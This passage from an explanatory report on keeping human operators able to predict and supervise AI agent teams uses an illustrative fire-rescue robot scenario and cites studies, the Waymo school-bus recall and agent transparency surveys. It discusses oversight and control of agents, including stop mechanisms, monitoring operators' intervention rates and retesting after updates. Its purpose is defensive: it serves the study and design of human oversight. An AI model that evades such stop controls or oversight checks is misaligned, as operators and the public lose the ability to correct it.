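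The way explanations are delivered also affects whether people notice them. Several people in the text group noticed the messages only in the later games, because they were watching the middle of the screen. An operator's display should therefore place text beside the robot it concerns, and might reserve sound for events that require the operator to act.

Expertise could explain why the same message helps one person and hinders another. The players in the 2026 Overcooked study rated their familiarity with games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. They scored lower with explanations, which is consistent with the results for Minecraft experts, but the study had too few inexperienced players to compare the two groups. People who know the task well may not need an explanation, though an explanation is more useful to people who know how to read a decision tree. Operators gain experience on the job, so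 a display that helps in their first week may slow them down a year later. Developers should test displays with both new and experienced operators, and let operators turn routine messages off.

### Explaining an agent or training it for people

Developers can also make an agent easier to work with by changing its behaviour. In *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates*, Kantack (2021) recorded 376 of his own decisions in Hanabi and built an agent that made the same choice 64% of the time. He then trained a second agent to score well when playing with the first. In a competition, the second agent partnered 21 people it had never played with and averaged 16.5 points, about four more than an agent trained by off-belief learning, a leading method. The second agent gave its partners no explanations, but it learned to put much more weight on making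 sure they knew which cards were safe to play.

Off-belief learning is one way to make agents easier to understand, because its basic form teaches them to act on what hints literally reveal instead of on private conventions. Agents trained this way received some of the highest ratings from the 241 people in the 2025 study. The 2024 Overcooked study came closest to comparing the two approaches, with a network trained with varied partners and trees that people could inspect. The network did better, but it was also the stronger player from the start.

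Some agents continue to adapt during use. In *NestRL* (2026), 25 people reported lower workload and more successful teamwork with an agent trained for mutual adaptation than with a comparison agent. The adaptive agent's performance improved from one episode to the next, while the comparison agent's stayed about the same. But adaptation can also make an agent less predictable. If robot 3 changes how long it waits, what the operator has learned about it may no longer hold. *Formulating Reinforcement Learning for Human-Robot Collaboration through Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) reports that an agent fine-tuned during use sometimes failed more often and responded more slowly, especially when people were under heavy mental load.

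For the rescue team, developers could include simulated operators and broken teammates in training, so that robots learn to leave the rubble when nobody comes. The operator would have one fewer failure to watch for, but she might still need a display for the others. To measure how much the display helps, developers could assign operators to four groups: original or retrained robots, each with or without the display. All groups would supervise the same missions, and the developers would compare their scores, missed failures and needless interruptions. If the display lowers scores with the retrained robots, the developers should remove its routine messages and test again.

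## Deciding on release and testing again after changes

After the tests, someone who did not build the robots should decide whether the fire service may use them. That person should have the thresholds in writing before seeing any results. Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues (2025), in *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk*, describe how their employer, the driverless-taxi company Waymo, divides this work. A specialist reports on each of twelve criteria, a committee of senior leaders recommends a decision, and a safety board makes the decision. The board also approves the targets in advance.

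### What an average can hide

Suppose the developers report that operators correctly judged 95% of the robots' stops at the rubble. This appears to meet the sample requirement of 90%. The table breaks the figure down. These and all later figures for the rescue robots are illustrative.

| What happens at the rubble | Share of stops | Operators right |
|---|---|---|
| A partner comes | 90% | 99% |
| No partner comes because a robot has broken down | 6% | 97% |
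| No partner comes because two robots from different training runs wait on opposite sides | 4% | 5% |

In the last case, the map shows two robots beside the rubble, so operators assume the robots are about to start work. Such stops are too rare to lower the average much. But a missed failure loses 15 points and a needless interruption loses 3, so the operators' mistakes lose about 624 points over 1,000 stops, and 570 of those points come from the last row.

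Averages of agents' own performance have the same weakness. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 language models as agents and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. One of their measures averages (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of repeated attempts at a task that succeed. An agent that always succeeds at half its tasks and always fails at the rest scores 1, while an equally accurate agent that succeeds half the time at every task scores 0. They leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that causes a catastrophe 1% of the time could still have a good average.

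### Reaching a decision

The next table separates the results by audience and type of team. The tests with each type of team included fires in new places and robots that broke down.

| Evidence | Required | Same training run | Mixed training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation right about all four robots for five steps | 95% | 97% | 52% |
| Developers' predictions about new missions that were right | 95% | 96% | 61% |
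| Operators who judged at least 90% of each kind of stop correctly | 90 of 100 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Wrong answers among those operators felt at least 95% sure of | At most 5% | 1% | 46% |
| Fire crew's decisions to go that were safe | 99% | 99.6% | 99.5% |
| Missions that investigators reconstructed without error | All | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |

The crew did well with both types of team because they followed a light at the foot of the stairs, so they did not need to predict the robots. But the operators were often wrong with mixed teams, even when they felt sure, and this rules out an unrestricted release.

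A release limited to robots from the same training run is reasonable, because software can enforce the limit by refusing to start a mission if the robots' version numbers differ. The fire service couldn't enforce a limit that excluded missions in which a robot breaks down, because nobody knows in advance which missions those will be. If operators had missed most breakdowns, the right decision would have been to refuse release until the developers had added an alarm or retrained the robots, and then passed a test on new missions.

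The release decision also has to cover situations nobody tested. Suppose no test mission included a second pile of rubble, a firefighter helping to clear it, or two broken robots. The fire service can rule out the first two. If each robot breaks down in 2% of missions, independently of the others, at least two will break down in about one mission in 430. Double breakdowns could be much more common than that, since the same heat may disable several robots at once. The developers should therefore test them before release.

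Approval can also limit how quickly a system is released. Favarò and colleagues describe restricting the conditions in which cars drive, introducing software in phases, capping the fleet's mileage and dividing that mileage between cities. The fire service could start with 50 missions at two stations and expand only if operators' predictions are as accurate there as they were in the tests.

### What to give operators and end users

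Operators and the fire crew need something short enough to remember.

| | Operators | Fire crew |
|---|---|---|
| Operating limits | Use four robots with the same version number, in buildings with one pile of rubble. | Do not help the robots clear the rubble. |
| Typical behaviour | A robot that reaches the rubble waits on its north side. A partner joins it within 50 seconds in more than nine stops out of ten. | Two robots carry each victim from behind the rubble down the stairs. The light stays red until they are clear. |
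| Known surprises | A robot at the rubble never gives up waiting. A broken robot sends no alarm. If robot 4 stops at the rubble, send robot 1, because no other robot will replace it. | A robot that is standing still may start moving without warning. |
| How to stop them | The red button stops all four. "Hold" stops the selected robot. Robots that stop on the stairs will block them. | Press the button on a robot's back to stop that robot. Radio the operator to stop the others. |

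IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, recommends giving users of language-model agents similar information, including the actions an agent may take, the user's responsibilities and a person to contact if the agent malfunctions. It also recommends that people who oversee agents learn about agents' common failures and receive regular refreshers.

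Developers publish much less than this about most commercial agents. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues searched for public information about 30 prominent agents, as of the end of 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, including risk evaluations, third-party testing and known incidents, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 fields (56%). Only four agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the model inside it: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

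Developers more often explained how to stop an agent. Twenty of the 30 agents had documented ways to pause or stop them, but four that can run autonomously had none. On some business platforms, customers could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw them from use.

Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents, and a developer may have done safety work without publishing it. But none of the eight kinds of information concerns whether users can predict what an agent will do. Even Claude Code, the only agent with information in all eight fields, could therefore have a complete entry without any of the evidence needed to meet the operators' requirement.

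### How understanding goes out of date

What people have learned about the robots may no longer hold after retraining, with a new partner or in a new kind of building, even if performance improves. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) had people play a game in which an AI advised them whether objects were defective. People earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 for accepting wrong advice, or could get a guaranteed correct answer but earn nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, and people could learn where it went wrong, for example on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. People earned more if the update only removed errors. If it introduced errors on objects where they had learned to trust the AI, they earned less than people whose AI had stayed at 80%.

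Someone who knows exactly where the original AI fails accepts its advice on the other 80% of objects and earns an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 cents per object. If all the updated AI's errors fall on objects where she trusts its advice, and she doesn't notice, her average drops to 0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 0.2 cents.

Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score, the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. They used more data to retrain a model that predicts deaths in hospital. A standard measure of how well it ranked patients by risk rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but its compatibility score was only 0.40. Developers can raise compatibility by penalising new errors during retraining. This reduces accuracy only a little at first, but very high compatibility can reduce it more.

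An update to Waymo's cars changed their behaviour in one critical situation. Waymo told the US road-safety regulator in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (NHTSA, 2025) that a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights then sometimes drove on, because the software classified them as being in the way. The feature that made cars avoid blocking buses existed before the update but had this effect only afterwards. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo knew of 12 citations and no collisions. In Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025), the company reported twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers have, but that average would not have shown that the cars' behaviour around school buses had changed.

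Waymo installed a fix in November, but the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents to the regulator that month, after the company had announced software updates, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past, according to the preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport-accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). A test after a fix should therefore include the people who advise or supervise the agents.

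### Showing people what has changed

*Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) tested ways to help people judge an update to an agent. The 280 participants watched an agent collect coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava, and corrected its moves. The program then replaced the agent's policy with whichever of a small set of trained policies agreed most with those corrections. This happened five times. Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse.

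Four groups received different information about each update:

- 69 people read only that the agent had changed, and the program adopted every update automatically.
- 62 saw the old and new policies side by side on the board they had just corrected.
- 76 saw them on a random board.
- 73 saw them on the board where their scores differed most.

The last three groups chose which policy to keep. The researchers counted a choice as correct if that policy scored better on average over 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the contrasting board chose correctly 72.7% of the time. Those who saw the board they had corrected did so 42.0% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. Seeing the same board again did help people judge the agent on that board. They recognised improvements there 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for the contrast group.

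The contrast group also ended up with better agents, which scored an average of 9.77, compared with 9.02 for the random-board group and 8.11 for people who saw no demonstration. The three groups that saw demonstrations did not differ significantly in satisfaction.

The study used one agent in a simple world, and its participants were not professional operators. A contrasting board could mislead people if an update helps in most situations but does harm in a rare one, or the reverse. For the rescue robots, developers could show the old and new teams side by side in the missions where their behaviour at the rubble differs most, and state how often such missions occur. They should then test whether operators can predict what the new team will do.

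### When to test again

Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) requires a fresh review after changes such as safety-relevant software updates, new areas and new vehicle platforms. A later version of IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* recommends defining such triggers in advance, because a change to one agent can affect others that work with it. It also suggests tracking how often people overrule agents and how quickly they respond. Very few interventions or very fast approvals may mean that people have stopped checking, even if the agents have not changed.

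Repeating every test after every change would be expensive. The smallest sufficient test covers the evidence that the change could have made invalid.

| Event | Smallest sufficient test |
|---|---|
| Developers retrain a robot | Run the old and new teams through the same 1,000 simulated missions, including breakdowns, and check the explanation against the new team. If behaviour at the rubble has changed, test operators on a mix of changed and unchanged stops. |
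| A robot from another training run joins | Simulate every team it could join, check the explanation for those teams, and test operators on both kinds of stop. |
| Firefighters start helping at the rubble | Hold supervised drills with real firefighters, and test both the operators and the crew. |
| The robots get new sensors or enter a new kind of building | Check the explanation in the new conditions and test operators there. Test the crew too if the stairs or the light differ. |
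| The map, instructions or training change | Test operators with the new material on missions they have not seen. The robots need no new test. |
| An operator is new or returns after months away | Give that person 20 stops where a partner comes and 20 where none does. |
| The robots surprise an operator, or the rate of interventions changes sharply | Suspend missions of that kind and replay the recorded ones. Check the explanation there, then test operators on similar stops. |
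| A language-model agent gets a new model, tool or instructions | Rerun a stored set of tasks several times each, with the agent alone and with its team. If its actions have changed, test whether users can predict the new ones. |
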